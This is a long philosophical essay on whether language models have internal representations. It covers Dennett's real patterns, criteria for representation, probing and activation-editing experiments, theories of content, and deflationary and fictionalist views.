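A wire connects two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, α and β, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing α makes the red light flash, and pressing β makes the green light flash. Scientists open the boxes and find a computer in each. Every press sends a long string of ones and zeros down the wire, and the strings keep changing. The scientists can trace how any string leads to its flash, but they can't find anything that all the strings for red have in common. When they tamper with a string, the amber light usually comes on.

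The solution is that two programmers have filled the computers with everyday facts, one in English and the other in Swedish. The α button makes box A send a sentence that is true according to its stored facts, and β makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence and checks it against its own facts. It flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything it can't decipher.

The scientists had a complete causal account of every flash but still couldn't say why α went with red. Boxes A and B run different programs on different stores of sentences, and their behavior matches because both stores are mostly correct about the same world. This explanation also predicts exceptions where one of the programmers got a fact wrong. The scientists could have described the red strings without mentioning meaning, as the ones that box B's program sorts into red. That description is correct,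 but it doesn't explain why box A sends strings of exactly that kind, and it gives no reason to call the exceptions errors.

The example of the boxes is Dennett's strongest answer to the sufficiency argument, since explaining the regularity seems to require content. Its weakness is that people put the content there by typing in sentences that already meant something, whereas nobody typed facts into a language model's weights. The example shows that content can explain a regularity in a machine whose every step we know, but it doesn't show how to tell which machines have content.

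### Applying the reply to a language model

When a model continues a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet", the list of its activations corresponds to the bit map. In Muse Glimmer, Meta's 30-billion-weight model, the output vectors of the 52 layers contain about 346,000 numbers per token. If each of the five words is one token, the total is about 1.7 million numbers, excluding those inside the layers.

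Next, we look for a shorter description of something the model does, such as "the verb agrees with the subject", which predicts "are" after "keys" however many words come between them. Then we count the exceptions. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) reports results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences of this type. GPT-2 always gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one when the subject was plural, and did so in 79 per cent of cases when the subject was singular. Human accuracy on the task is 85 per cent.

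Suppose these rates hold for 500 singular and 500 plural sentences. Listing which verb the model assigns the higher probability in each takes 1,000 bits. Coding only the exceptions to the agreement rule takes about 371 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule, which don't increase with the number of sentences. Agreement is therefore a real pattern in GPT-2's output by Dennett's definition, though a noisy one for singular subjects. Someone who doesn't need an exact record can use the rule alone and still be correct about nine times in ten.

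The rule also groups cases that the arithmetic handles one at a time. "Keys", "dogs" and "senators" produce different activations, but in each case the model should prefer "are". Someone who only ran the multiplications could miss what these cases have in common, as the Martians did with the brokers.

A sceptic can agree with all of this, since the rule includes no claim that any activation stands for "plural". The sceptic can still hope for a mathematical description that is just as short and has fewer exceptions.

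Dennett considered a similar hope on the part of Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and desires with a much better pattern. Dennett allowed that this might happen, but pointed out that a description can always predict more by including more detail, and that it is no improvement if it ends up nearly as long as the bit map. By this standard, the sceptic's better mathematics has to be short as well as accurate. It is uncertain whether anyone will find such mathematics, and the fact that the arithmetic is complete doesn't make it more or less likely.

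### Patterns in behaviour and states inside

The main difficulty in using Dennett's reply to defend representations is that his patterns are chiefly patterns in behaviour. He has no doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. He treats the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it as a separate hypothesis, plausible but far from certain. Jerry Fodor disagreed, and held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the head.

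A second set of dot pictures in *Real Patterns* shows why behaviour can't settle the matter. The program scatters black dots around five positions, which gives blurred bands with no edges. It then repeatedly picks a random vertical strip three dots high and gives all three dots the majority colour, until the bands have fairly sharp edges. The result looks much like the earlier noisy bars, which were made the opposite way, by adding noise to sharp bars. A close look can reveal the difference, but "bars" is an efficient description of both.

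Dennett's best-known case comes from his 1977 review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. A designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who took it seriously could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no instruction to get the queen out early. The tendency came from the way its parts worked together.

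Dennett later called this *tacit* representation, in which a system has information only in the way it operates. The nine-weight layer that outputs the larger of two numbers is similar, because no part of it stands for the rule it follows. In the cognitive-science sense, however, a representation needs a vehicle, and tacit representation has no particular state that could be one. So evidence that a language model behaves as if it knew a rule of grammar isn't enough to show that it represents that rule.

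The queen example weakens some claims about language models more than others. The program's tendency to move its queen early was constant, so the program never had to keep track of it. The rule that verbs agree with their subjects is also constant, and a model could follow it without any state that stands for the rule. But whether the subject is plural varies from sentence to sentence. If the model predicts the right verb after both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", its activations must differ between the two, and the difference must reach the position where it predicts the verb. This doesn't show that the model has a single state for plural subjects, since the difference could take an unrelated form for every noun. We would have to look inside the model to find out.

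Dennett thinks an internal state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can predict from the intentional stance. We might say that one state of a thermostat, his example, is about the temperature of a room, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If the device also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, each addition would leave fewer other things that its states could be about, until in practice only one interpretation remained. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real representation suddenly begins.

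This account helpfully connects behaviour with internal states, but it makes representation a matter of degree. A language model that takes in only text has one narrow connection to the world. Its states may still have many uses in producing further text, and those uses also limit what the states could be about. How much the model represents depends on what its states do, which we can't determine from the behavioural pattern alone.

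### Whether patterns depend on an observer

Under Dennett's definition, a pattern seems to be real whether or not anyone finds it useful, because the existence of a shorter description is a fact about the data that people may fail to see. If we wrote the dots of one noisy picture as a string of hexadecimal digits, the bars would still be there, but hardly anyone would spot them. Creatures with other senses might see patterns that we can't. The definition therefore seems to stop the sceptic from accepting a pattern as a convenience for researchers while denying that it is a fact about the model.

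But Dennett also ties patterns to possible observers, and says that the choice between rival patterns can be up to us. In his example, Brown and Jones use different methods to predict what a woman called Ella will do. Both methods do well in the long run, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the error as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

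The same could happen with a language model. One researcher might say that it tracks the subject's number and another that it tracks the most prominent noun, each allowing for some errors. If nothing could decide between them, "the model represents the subject as plural" would be a weaker claim than it sounds. Because of remarks like these, some readers think that Dennett treats content as a convenience. In *True Believers* he rejects this reading, arguing that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but that how well it works is an objective matter. Astrologers also find patterns, but Dennett observes that no one has got rich by betting on them.

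John Haugeland, in "Pattern and Being" (1993), thought that this left something out. Compressing data requires a list of elements to start from, such as dots, and recognising a pattern requires some difference between getting it right and getting it wrong. He thought this difference came from standards that observers insist on. Chess players decide what counts as a rook, but their wishes don't affect whether a particular piece meets that standard, and one that moves diagonally fails. For language models, this suggests asking what result would make a researcher withdraw the claim that a state stands for "plural". If no result would, the researcher isn't holding the claim to any standard.

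James Ladyman and Don Ross go further in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They ask what could be tracked from any physically possible point of view, rather than by actual observers. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that someone with information about part of it could predict more. It must also capture information about the world that no other description captures. They apply these conditions to everything, including the objects of physics, so a belief or a grammatical category doesn't have a lower status than an electron merely because it is a pattern.

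Others have tried to make the test more exact. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. Millhouse (2021) instead counts a physical system as a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation that maps the system to the pattern. This condition is useful for language models because, if it took a huge program to translate activations into "singular" and "plural", we would suspect that the program, rather than the model, was working out grammatical number.

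None of these proposals guarantees a single correct description. In Ella's case, Ladyman and Ross could say that both patterns are real if each captures something the other misses. But whether the patterns are real would then be a fact about Ella, and no longer a choice that Brown and Jones make. A sceptic who wants to dismiss representations as merely convenient would have to show that they add nothing to our other descriptions.

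### The 2026 exchange on linguistic structure

The linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) hold that linguistic structure is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, in both people and language models. The processes behind subject-verb agreement in a model are probably messy, and may match categories like "grammatical subject" only roughly. Futrell and Mahowald argue that this doesn't make the categories a mistake, because a theory that mentioned only the neural circuits would be hopelessly complex. It would be like the theory of aliens who use atomic physics to predict that a person will walk to a coffee shop, but don't know that the person wants coffee.

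They also use the idea to explain why language models work. A model that predicts text well must have found a compressed description of it, which is possible partly because language has structure. They compare this to the fraction 3227/555, which is 5.8144144..., with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the digits before it. Language is less regular, but its structure also saves work.

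The argument makes it likely that a successful model exploits linguistic structure in some way. It doesn't show that particular states stand for the categories linguists use, and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that it does. They say linguists shouldn't "declare victory" when they find a compressible pattern in behaviour. For contrast, they imagine an ideal result in which one number inside a model is positive exactly when one word stands in a certain grammatical relation to another, but they add that no real experiment will be that clean.

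In *The language of real patterns*, the philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman (2026) ask whether these patterns are in the sentences that people and models produce or in the processes that produce them. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition study the processes, and may not learn much from success in modelling the sentences. Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that the analogy with the Game of Life reverses the levels. In the Game of Life, a simple, exact rule is at the bottom, and complicated patterns such as gliders are above it. Formal grammar, with its exact rules, looks more like the bottom level than like a glider.

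In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably no single thing in the head corresponds to this belief, but it is still useful for prediction. Grammatical categories may similarly be a tidy description of a messy underlying mechanism.

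This answers the objection about levels, because the definition of a real pattern doesn't require the lower level to be simpler. It is a weaker answer to the question of where the patterns are. If a grammatical category can be real without matching any mechanism, it can be real in a model that has no internal state for it. Futrell and Mahowald can accept this because they are defending linguistic theory, but someone defending representations can't, since a representation has to be somewhere in the system.

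Millière (2026), in *Keeping it real*, argues that many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, so the term doesn't capture what is distinctive about an algorithm, which specifies the steps a system goes through. He thinks that language models carry out specific algorithms and that researchers can test which ones. They would copy part of the activations from a run on "The keys to the cabinet" into a run on "The key to the cabinet". If that part encodes the subject's number, the model should switch from "is" to "are", and the same swap should work across many other sentences. The formal theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which relates a simple causal model to a detailed one. To prevent researchers from reading an algorithm into any network they like, he wants the link between activations and grammar to be reasonably simple and to hold up in new cases.

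Futrell and Mahowald welcome such tests but doubt that the answers will be as clear-cut as he hopes. A tool that is too flexible can find structure that isn't in the model, and networks and brains both do much of their work approximately. They expect that linguists will have to get used to answers that are a matter of degree. The disagreement is partly about what the experiments will find. If the swap reliably changed the verb, that would be evidence that the model has a state that carries the subject's number and uses it. Measuring how far the model's output can be compressed can't provide that evidence.

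## The case that models contain states that stand for things

Realists hold that some of a model's activations are representations in the sense that cognitive scientists use for brains. To defend this, they have to explain what makes a state a representation and more than a step in the calculation.

The philosopher William Ramsey complained in 2017 that people who work on neural networks had stopped making this distinction and called almost anything between a network's input and its output a representation. The representational theory of mind, he wrote, was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he considered "utterly vacuous". If that is all the word means, the sceptic easily wins the argument, because "this activation represents a plural" would mean only that the activation affects the output, which the low-level account already covers. Realists therefore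 need conditions for calling something a representation that many activations fail to meet.

### Two sets of conditions

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is plural:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
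- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Ramsey's complaint and answers it with four conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature z if all of them hold:

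- **Information:** R carries information about z.
- **Exploitability:** the system can exploit that information.
- **Behaviour:** exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- **Role:** R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient, but takes no position on whether each is necessary. Under these conditions, a map can carry information about something without representing it. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the printer had in stock. A driver uses the map to find the way, which has nothing to do with ink supplies, so the map represents the streets but not the ink supplies. If people could use the map only to mop up milk, it would fail the exploitability condition even for the streets.

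Behaviour is "robust" if it still works when conditions change a little. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel gets to a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation in terms of nerve impulses would differ for each route. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers them all. Dennett's stockbroker example makes a similar point about outward behaviour, whereas Yetman ties the point to a state inside the animal.

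Yetman argues for representations in language models partly by elimination. The rival explanation is that a model works like a look-up table, which stores inputs with their outputs and retrieves them. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 13, but some models cope well with inputs unlike any in their training, such as Othello positions from parts of the game that researchers had left out. A defender of tables could suggest a looser kind that groups new inputs with similar stored ones. A translation program that has stored French words for "cat" and "kitten" could match "kitty" to "kitten", which shares more pairs of letters with it than "cat" does. Yetman replies that these groups are themselves representations of features of the input.

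This reply makes it rather easy for a system to count as having representations, which was Ramsey's complaint. The elimination also overlooks systems that neither use a look-up table nor represent their rule. The nine-weight layer that returns the larger of two numbers is one example, since no part of it stands for its rule. Yetman accepts that behaviour alone can't show that a system has representations, so the case depends on tests of what happens inside the system.

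### Measuring information

Both lists start from *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average number of bits needed to record X. H(X | Y) is the average number still needed by someone who already knows Y.

Suppose that half of a set of prompts end in a plural word such as "these" and half in a singular one such as "this". Suppose also that one of the model's activations is positive for 90 per cent of the plural words and for 10 per cent of the singular ones. Without looking at the activation, recording whether a word is plural takes 1 bit. For someone who knows the activation's sign, it takes

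−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits. It would be 1 bit if the sign always matched the word and 0 if the two were unrelated.

If the activation were positive for 10 per cent of the plural words and 90 per cent of the singular ones, the answer would again be 0.531 bits, because the measure doesn't depend on which sign goes with which kind of word. It is also symmetric, as Yetman points out, so the words carry as much information about the activation as the activation does about the words. Nobody thinks that the word "these" stands for an activation, so representation must require more than information.

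Nobody can calculate the mutual information directly for thousands of activations at once, so Harding uses probes to put a lower limit on it. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, in bits, can't be smaller than H(X | Y), the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If half the words are plural and a probe for plural words has an expected loss of 0.6 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.4 bits about whether the word is plural. A probe that fails proves much less, because a different one might succeed.

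Information is also easy to find inside a language model. The model computes its activations from the text, so no layer can contain more information about a sentence than the sentence does. Later layers may only make some of it easier to extract. A powerful enough probe could recover the words from the activations and compute which ones are plural, even if the model never did. Researchers therefore prefer small probes. Yetman compares this to a treasure hunt on which an adult gets stuck. If another adult can follow the clues, that person may simply be cleverer, but if a child can follow them, the first adult surely could too. Likewise, if a small linear probe can read the information, the later layers of the model probably could as well, though researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether they do.

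### Editing "these"

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an intervention. After the prompt "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". Researchers find the activations that seem to mark "these" as plural and change them to the values that go with a singular word. If "apple" then becomes more likely than "apples", they have causal evidence that the model uses those activations.

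To meet Harding's information criterion, a probe would first have to tell plural from singular on many prompts with words such as "these", "those", "this" and "that". To test whether the model uses this information, researchers would then blur the activations so that the probe could no longer tell plural from singular, and check whether the model got worse at choosing the right noun. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so the edit has to blur the property for every plausible probe, or in practice for a good sample of them.

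The edit must also leave other properties alone, because the same activations can carry information about several. Harding gives the example "The man with the children [blank] at us", which a model should complete with "waves" and not "wave". An edit meant to remove information about which nouns are plural might also disrupt information about which noun goes with the verb. The model would then no longer clearly favor "waves" over "wave", and researchers would wrongly attribute this to the loss of plural information. To check for this, they can run probes for other properties before and after the edit. For the word "these", they might check that a probe can still tell whether it refers to something near or far away.

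Harding tests for misrepresentation by starting with a mistake and trying to correct it. In an invented example, the Google model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the relevant activations towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. In the "these" example, the edit instead causes the mistake, because it gives a plural word the state that goes with singular words. Undoing the edit brings "apples" back.

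The same experiment covers most of Yetman's list. A successful small probe is evidence of information and exploitability, and the effect of the edit is evidence of a causal role. Behaviour is the most demanding condition because it requires the state to help the model with plurals in many circumstances. The edit should also have an effect after "I ate these three small green", and it should make "was" more likely after "These". If it worked only after "I ate", the model would have little more than a rule for that phrase. The change must also fit the supposed content, so an edit that made the model confuse dogs with horses would count against saying that the state stands for a plural.

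If editing a state doesn't change a model's output, that doesn't prove the state has no role, because the model may have a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that catches fire from burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either alone would have burned it down, so preventing only one wouldn't have saved it. Researchers can test for backups in a model by rerunning the same input, blocking each suspected cause separately and then both together.

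These conditions largely answer Ramsey. They exclude the many activations that affect the output without carrying usable information about any feature researchers can name, and others that carry information the model never uses. But some very simple devices come close to meeting them. The current in a doorbell's wire carries information about whether someone is pressing the button, and it makes the bell ring. It is hard to say whether the bell's behaviour is robust enough to count, and Yetman accepts that no fixed threshold for robustness applies everywhere. In a case like this, saying that the current represents the visitor adds little to saying that it causes the ringing.

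### Tasks and mistakes

Harding and Yetman disagree on two points, one of which is whether representation should be defined relative to a task. Harding defines it this way, where a task is a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. On her view, the model's state at the word "these" represents a plural for the task of choosing the next noun, but may or may not do so for other tasks. Yetman objects that this definition loses much of what makes representations useful in explanations. A map of Toronto, for example, helps explain how someone gets between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

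Yetman seems right about explanation, since generality is the main thing representations are supposed to add to the arithmetic. Harding's version is closer to the evidence, because every experiment uses a particular set of inputs. The two views differ little in practice. Yetman also says that a behaviour's robustness depends on the task and the environment, so researchers on either view should claim a representation only for the cases they have good reason to think it covers.

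The second disagreement is over whether a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding says it must, because misrepresentation is supposed to explain a model's failures. Yetman drops this requirement and objects to the reasoning behind it, since an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. In one of Yetman's two examples, a driver consistently reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round and keeps getting lost. In the other, the map shows only the highways correctly, but the driver uses only highways and always arrives.

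The examples do show that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself. They also reveal a problem with Harding's test, which counts a state as misrepresenting something only if correcting it improves the output. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help the highway driver, so the test wouldn't count the map's plain errors as misrepresentation. But neither example shows that something can be a representation if it can't be wrong. Yetman calls one map accurate and the other inaccurate, which already assumes that maps can be right or wrong about streets.

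Realists also have a strong reason to keep the requirement that a representation can be mistaken, because a purely mathematical description seems unable to account for mistakes. However, whether a state counts as mistaken may depend on which simpler description of the model a researcher chooses. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for mistakes redundant for their purposes, but only because they study representations of truth, and a state that can mark sentences as true can also mark a false one as true.

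### What fixes the content

Both lists help to decide whether a state is a representation, but neither explains why it represents one thing and not another that usually occurs with it. Yetman says that the paper doesn't cover how content is determined. But the exploitability condition requires the system to use information "in a content-relevant way", which is hard to apply until we know what the content is. Philosophers have several theories of what determines content, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy conditions from each of the leading ones.

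Informational theories start from examples such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is the case only if, given the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable. On either version, a successful probe for plural words is evidence that the activations carry information about plurals. The main objection is that a state carries information about too many things. A state that is reliably active at "these" also carries information that the writer probably had several objects in mind and that a plural noun is likely to follow. Dretske's strict version would also rule out mistakes, because a state could never occur when what it indicates is false. His solution was to fix a state's content by what it indicates at the end of a learning period, after which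 the state can occur even when that content is false.

According to structural theories, a set of internal states represents a domain if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain, just as distances between symbols on a map mirror distances between places. Word vectors often have this kind of structure. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". But very different things can have the same structure. Three states in a row could equally well mirror small, medium and large or cold, warm and hot. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure may therefore leave open which of several things a state refers to, and they suggest combining it with other conditions.

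Teleological theories hold that a state's content depends on its function. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies, and the philosopher Karen Neander concludes that they represent small, dark, moving things. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a model's states functions in a similar way, because it favours weights that reduce prediction error. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in a direction that lowers the error, but they don't think this matters, because in both cases a state can work properly or malfunction. This distinction gives the theory a natural account of mistakes. The main objection is that a history of selection is often compatible with several functions. The toad's states were useful because small, dark, moving things were often flies,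 so one could also say that they represent flies, or food. Similarly, a state in a language model may have helped to predict text by tracking patterns in the text, whatever in the world produced those patterns, or both.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case is strong because models meet conditions from all these theories. However, their evidence comes from different states in different models. A small model that plays Othello supplies most of the evidence for information and causal effects, while the evidence for structure comes largely from how other models handle colours and directions. A single state that met every condition and had the same content according to each theory would be more convincing. Until someone finds one, a realist can be fairly confident that a state is about something but still unsure what it is about.

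### The world or only text

The most important uncertainty about content is whether a language model's states could be about anything besides text. Even "these" raises the question, because the state could stand for the grammatical form of the word or for there being more than one apple. The two usually go together, but we say "these scissors" even when there is only one pair. Researchers could find out which distinction the state follows by checking its value in a sentence about a single pair of scissors. But the model learns from other words that there is only one pair, so a sceptic could still say that the state is about a more complicated pattern of words.

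Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for a limit of this kind in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and becomes good at imitating one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller expect the octopus won't be able to say anything sensible about how the catapult works, because it can't connect the words to the object.

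Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus represents the catapult. They say it clearly carries information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will say about it. This seems to assume an ability the octopus lacks in the thought experiment, at least when the device is newly invented. Their better reply is that a capable enough octopus could hypothesize about what sort of world would produce such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models form such explicit hypotheses.

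The sceptic might instead say that representing cats requires some causal contact with cats. Causal theories of content explain well why a photograph shows one identical twin and not the other, although it looks equally like both. The twin it shows is the one who was in front of the camera. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats do cause a model's states, through the people who see cats and write about them. They add that the causal connection needn't run directly from the thing represented to the state that represents it. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm without being caused by it, since a fall in air pressure causes both.

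These replies show that learning from text doesn't rule out content about the world, but they don't show that any particular state has such content. The chain from a cat to an activation passes through an observer, a sentence and a string of tokens, and the chain alone doesn't determine whether the activation is about the cat or one of those intermediate steps. The case for barometers is also stronger because people use them to prepare for storms.

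The argument matters less than it once did, for two reasons. Many models now take in images as well as text, so an argument based on the lack of sensory input applies only to some models. Goldstein and Levinstein also note, in the published 2026 version of their paper, that later stages of training add rewards for things other than predicting text. If some of those rewards depend on getting facts right, there is more reason, on a teleological theory, to say that the resulting states are about the world.

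The sufficiency argument hardly depends on whether models represent the wider world or only text, because a state that stands only for the grammatical form of a word is still a representation. A sceptic who says that models represent "merely" patterns in text has therefore accepted that they have representations. Yetman accordingly defends representations while staying neutral on what they are about.

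### Following a rule and merely fitting it

A model that has a state for plural words may still not know the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. A system's behaviour can fit a rule that the system doesn't represent, as with Dennett's chess program. Yetman gives the example of a driver who gets to a school by turning right every time, but only because she finds right turns more comfortable. W. V. Quine made a similar objection to Noam Chomsky in 1970. He argued that many sets of grammatical rules fit the way people speak, and asked how anyone could tell which set guides them if they can't state it.

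Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies an answer that the philosopher Martin Davies gave in 1990. A system has *explicit* knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed, as some older AI programs do. It merely *conforms* to a rule if its outputs fit. Davies's *tacit knowledge* lies between the two. The system doesn't store the rule as a statement, but a single internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. (This asks for more than Dennett did when he called a rule tacit.)

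Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It answers "Paris" to various prompts about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to prompts about the Brandenburg Gate. It might have memorised the answer to each prompt separately, or it might handle all the Eiffel Tower prompts through one common mechanism. Both could produce identical outputs, but an intervention would distinguish them. Altering the common mechanism would change the answer to every Eiffel Tower prompt and no Brandenburg Gate prompt, while altering one memorised answer would affect only one prompt. The nine-weight layer shows the same difference. Removing the term ReLU(y − x) makes the layer wrong for every pair in which y is larger than x, whereas deleting one line from a table of pairs affects only that pair.

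Davies set three constraints. *Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs mean something, which a program that deals in sentences easily satisfies. *Causal systematicity* requires that a common mechanism handle inputs that are alike in meaning. *Syntactic structure* requires that those inputs also share some internal property that sends them to the common mechanism. Davies thought that neural networks which spread each item over many activations would fail the last constraint, because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee".

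Budding replies that the constraint is too strict for modern language models. Inputs with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and Budding argues that it should be enough for this closeness to lead the model to process them similarly. "Coffee" does start out as the same vector in both phrases, with the patterns diverging only in later layers, but paraphrases that use different words still need Budding's weaker constraint. However, closeness doesn't guarantee a common mechanism, since a model has to treat "key" and "keys" differently when it chooses a verb, even though they are close in meaning. Budding's case therefore depends mainly on interventions.

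The main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city, and found that the change usually carried over to paraphrases. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so it is unclear where the common mechanism is.

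If the evidence holds up, it answers Quine's question for language models, because interventions can distinguish between rules that fit the behaviour equally well. It doesn't quite show that the models have representations. Davies requires the inputs and outputs to have meaning, but the mechanism that connects them need not stand for anything, and Budding follows him in this. A sceptic could accept that a model tacitly knows a rule and still deny that any of the model's internal states has content.

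### Stricter conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set four further requirements for calling a state belief-like. *Accuracy* requires that most of the sentences it marks as true be true, on subjects where the model should know the answers. *Coherence* requires these verdicts to be consistent, so a model that accepts "Paris is in France" rejects "Paris is not in France". *Uniformity* requires the state to mark truth in the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. For example, shifting the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make the model less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for plurals. A plural subject calls for a plural verb, but what a model should write given a belief depends on what else it is trying to do, since a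 true belief helps a liar as much as an honest speaker.

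## The view that representation is a useful way of speaking

Even if a language model passed every test for representing something, people could still disagree about content. Suppose a small model has learned to predict moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. A probe can read from the model's activations which squares hold black discs, and editing those activations changes the moves the model predicts. A realist concludes that the activations stand for the board. Some philosophers also say "the model represents the board" but deny that this states any fact beyond what the activations track and cause.

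### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018) explains this position with a machine that adds. Two mappings describe the machine. The *realization function* sorts its physical states into structures, such as numerals, and the *interpretation function* assigns each numeral a number. The machine adds if the states mapped to 2 and 3 cause the state mapped to 5, and likewise for other sums. In the Othello model, the realization function would pick out the activations that matter for predicting moves, and the interpretation function would assign "black disc on D3" to one pattern and "white disc on D3" to another.

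Egan is a realist about the structures, or vehicles. She compares them to genes, which biologists identify by their role in producing proteins while ignoring much of their chemistry. She treats contents differently. Her *theory proper* covers the mathematical function a system computes, the algorithm, the structures it works on, and whatever those structures reliably occur with in normal conditions. For Othello, that would include the fact that a certain pattern normally occurs when a black disc is on D3. Egan holds that such a theory is enough to explain the system's successes and occasional failures. She calls the claim that the pattern *represents* the disc an *intentional gloss*, an informal description that links the theory to the ability researchers wanted to explain.

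Her main reason is that the facts don't settle what a state represents. In her example, a frog's fly-catching state, like the toad's, could be said to represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what one is explaining. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment will say "fly", and someone studying how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". Similarly, on Egan's view, one researcher might say that the Othello activations represent the board and another that they summarise the moves so far, without either necessarily having missed anything.

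The choice of content is constrained, however. Nobody could justify saying that a system's states represent the Dow Jones index unless those states followed the market, which would take a causal connection to it. And once researchers settle on "black disc on D3" as a state's content, the state is mistaken whenever it occurs with a white disc there. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, Egan says that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. This lets the sceptic talk about a model's mistakes without granting that content is part of the explanation.

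For Egan, "the model represents the board" is correct if the model has structures that track the board and help produce its predictions, and if this description suits what the speaker is trying to explain.

Egan's account supports the sufficiency argument less than it might seem to. A chip contains voltages, and treating them as numbers is an interpretation. Egan accepts this and calls the numbers *mathematical content*. She sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, because the mathematical description is justified by how well it captures the causal organisation. She includes mathematical content in the theory proper because it applies in any environment. If someone used the same move symbols as cues for stage lights, the arithmetic would stay the same, but talk of a board would no longer be useful. A sceptic who borrows Egan's claim that the computation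 explains everything therefore has to accept that the computation involves interpretation.

### Pragmatism about vehicles, and fictionalism

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, defends *representational pragmatism*. On this view, a state is a representation if researchers can repeatedly pick it out with some probe and if manipulating it has the effects they would expect from its supposed role. The second requirement prevents them from choosing an arbitrary set of activations and calling it a representation of the board. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, count Cao as a pragmatist about vehicles as well as contents, a position that goes further than Egan's. On this position, a different probe might pick out different activations, and no further fact would make one set the real vehicle.

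On this view, "The model represents the board" is short for a longer claim that includes a probe and a purpose. The claim can still be false, because Cao's conditions would fail if editing the activations had no effect on the predicted moves, or an effect unrelated to the board. Harding suggests that her tests could count as a kind of representational pragmatism, since researchers can use them without first deciding which theory of representation is right.

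Fictionalists keep talking about representations but don't take such talk to be literally true. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is correct in the stories even though no such person lived there. A fictionalist would say that "the model represents the board" is likewise false if taken literally but correct within a fiction that researchers find useful. Mark Sprevak's *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013) explores this idea for brains. If fictionalism works, researchers can keep talking this way without having to explain how anything in nature comes to have content.

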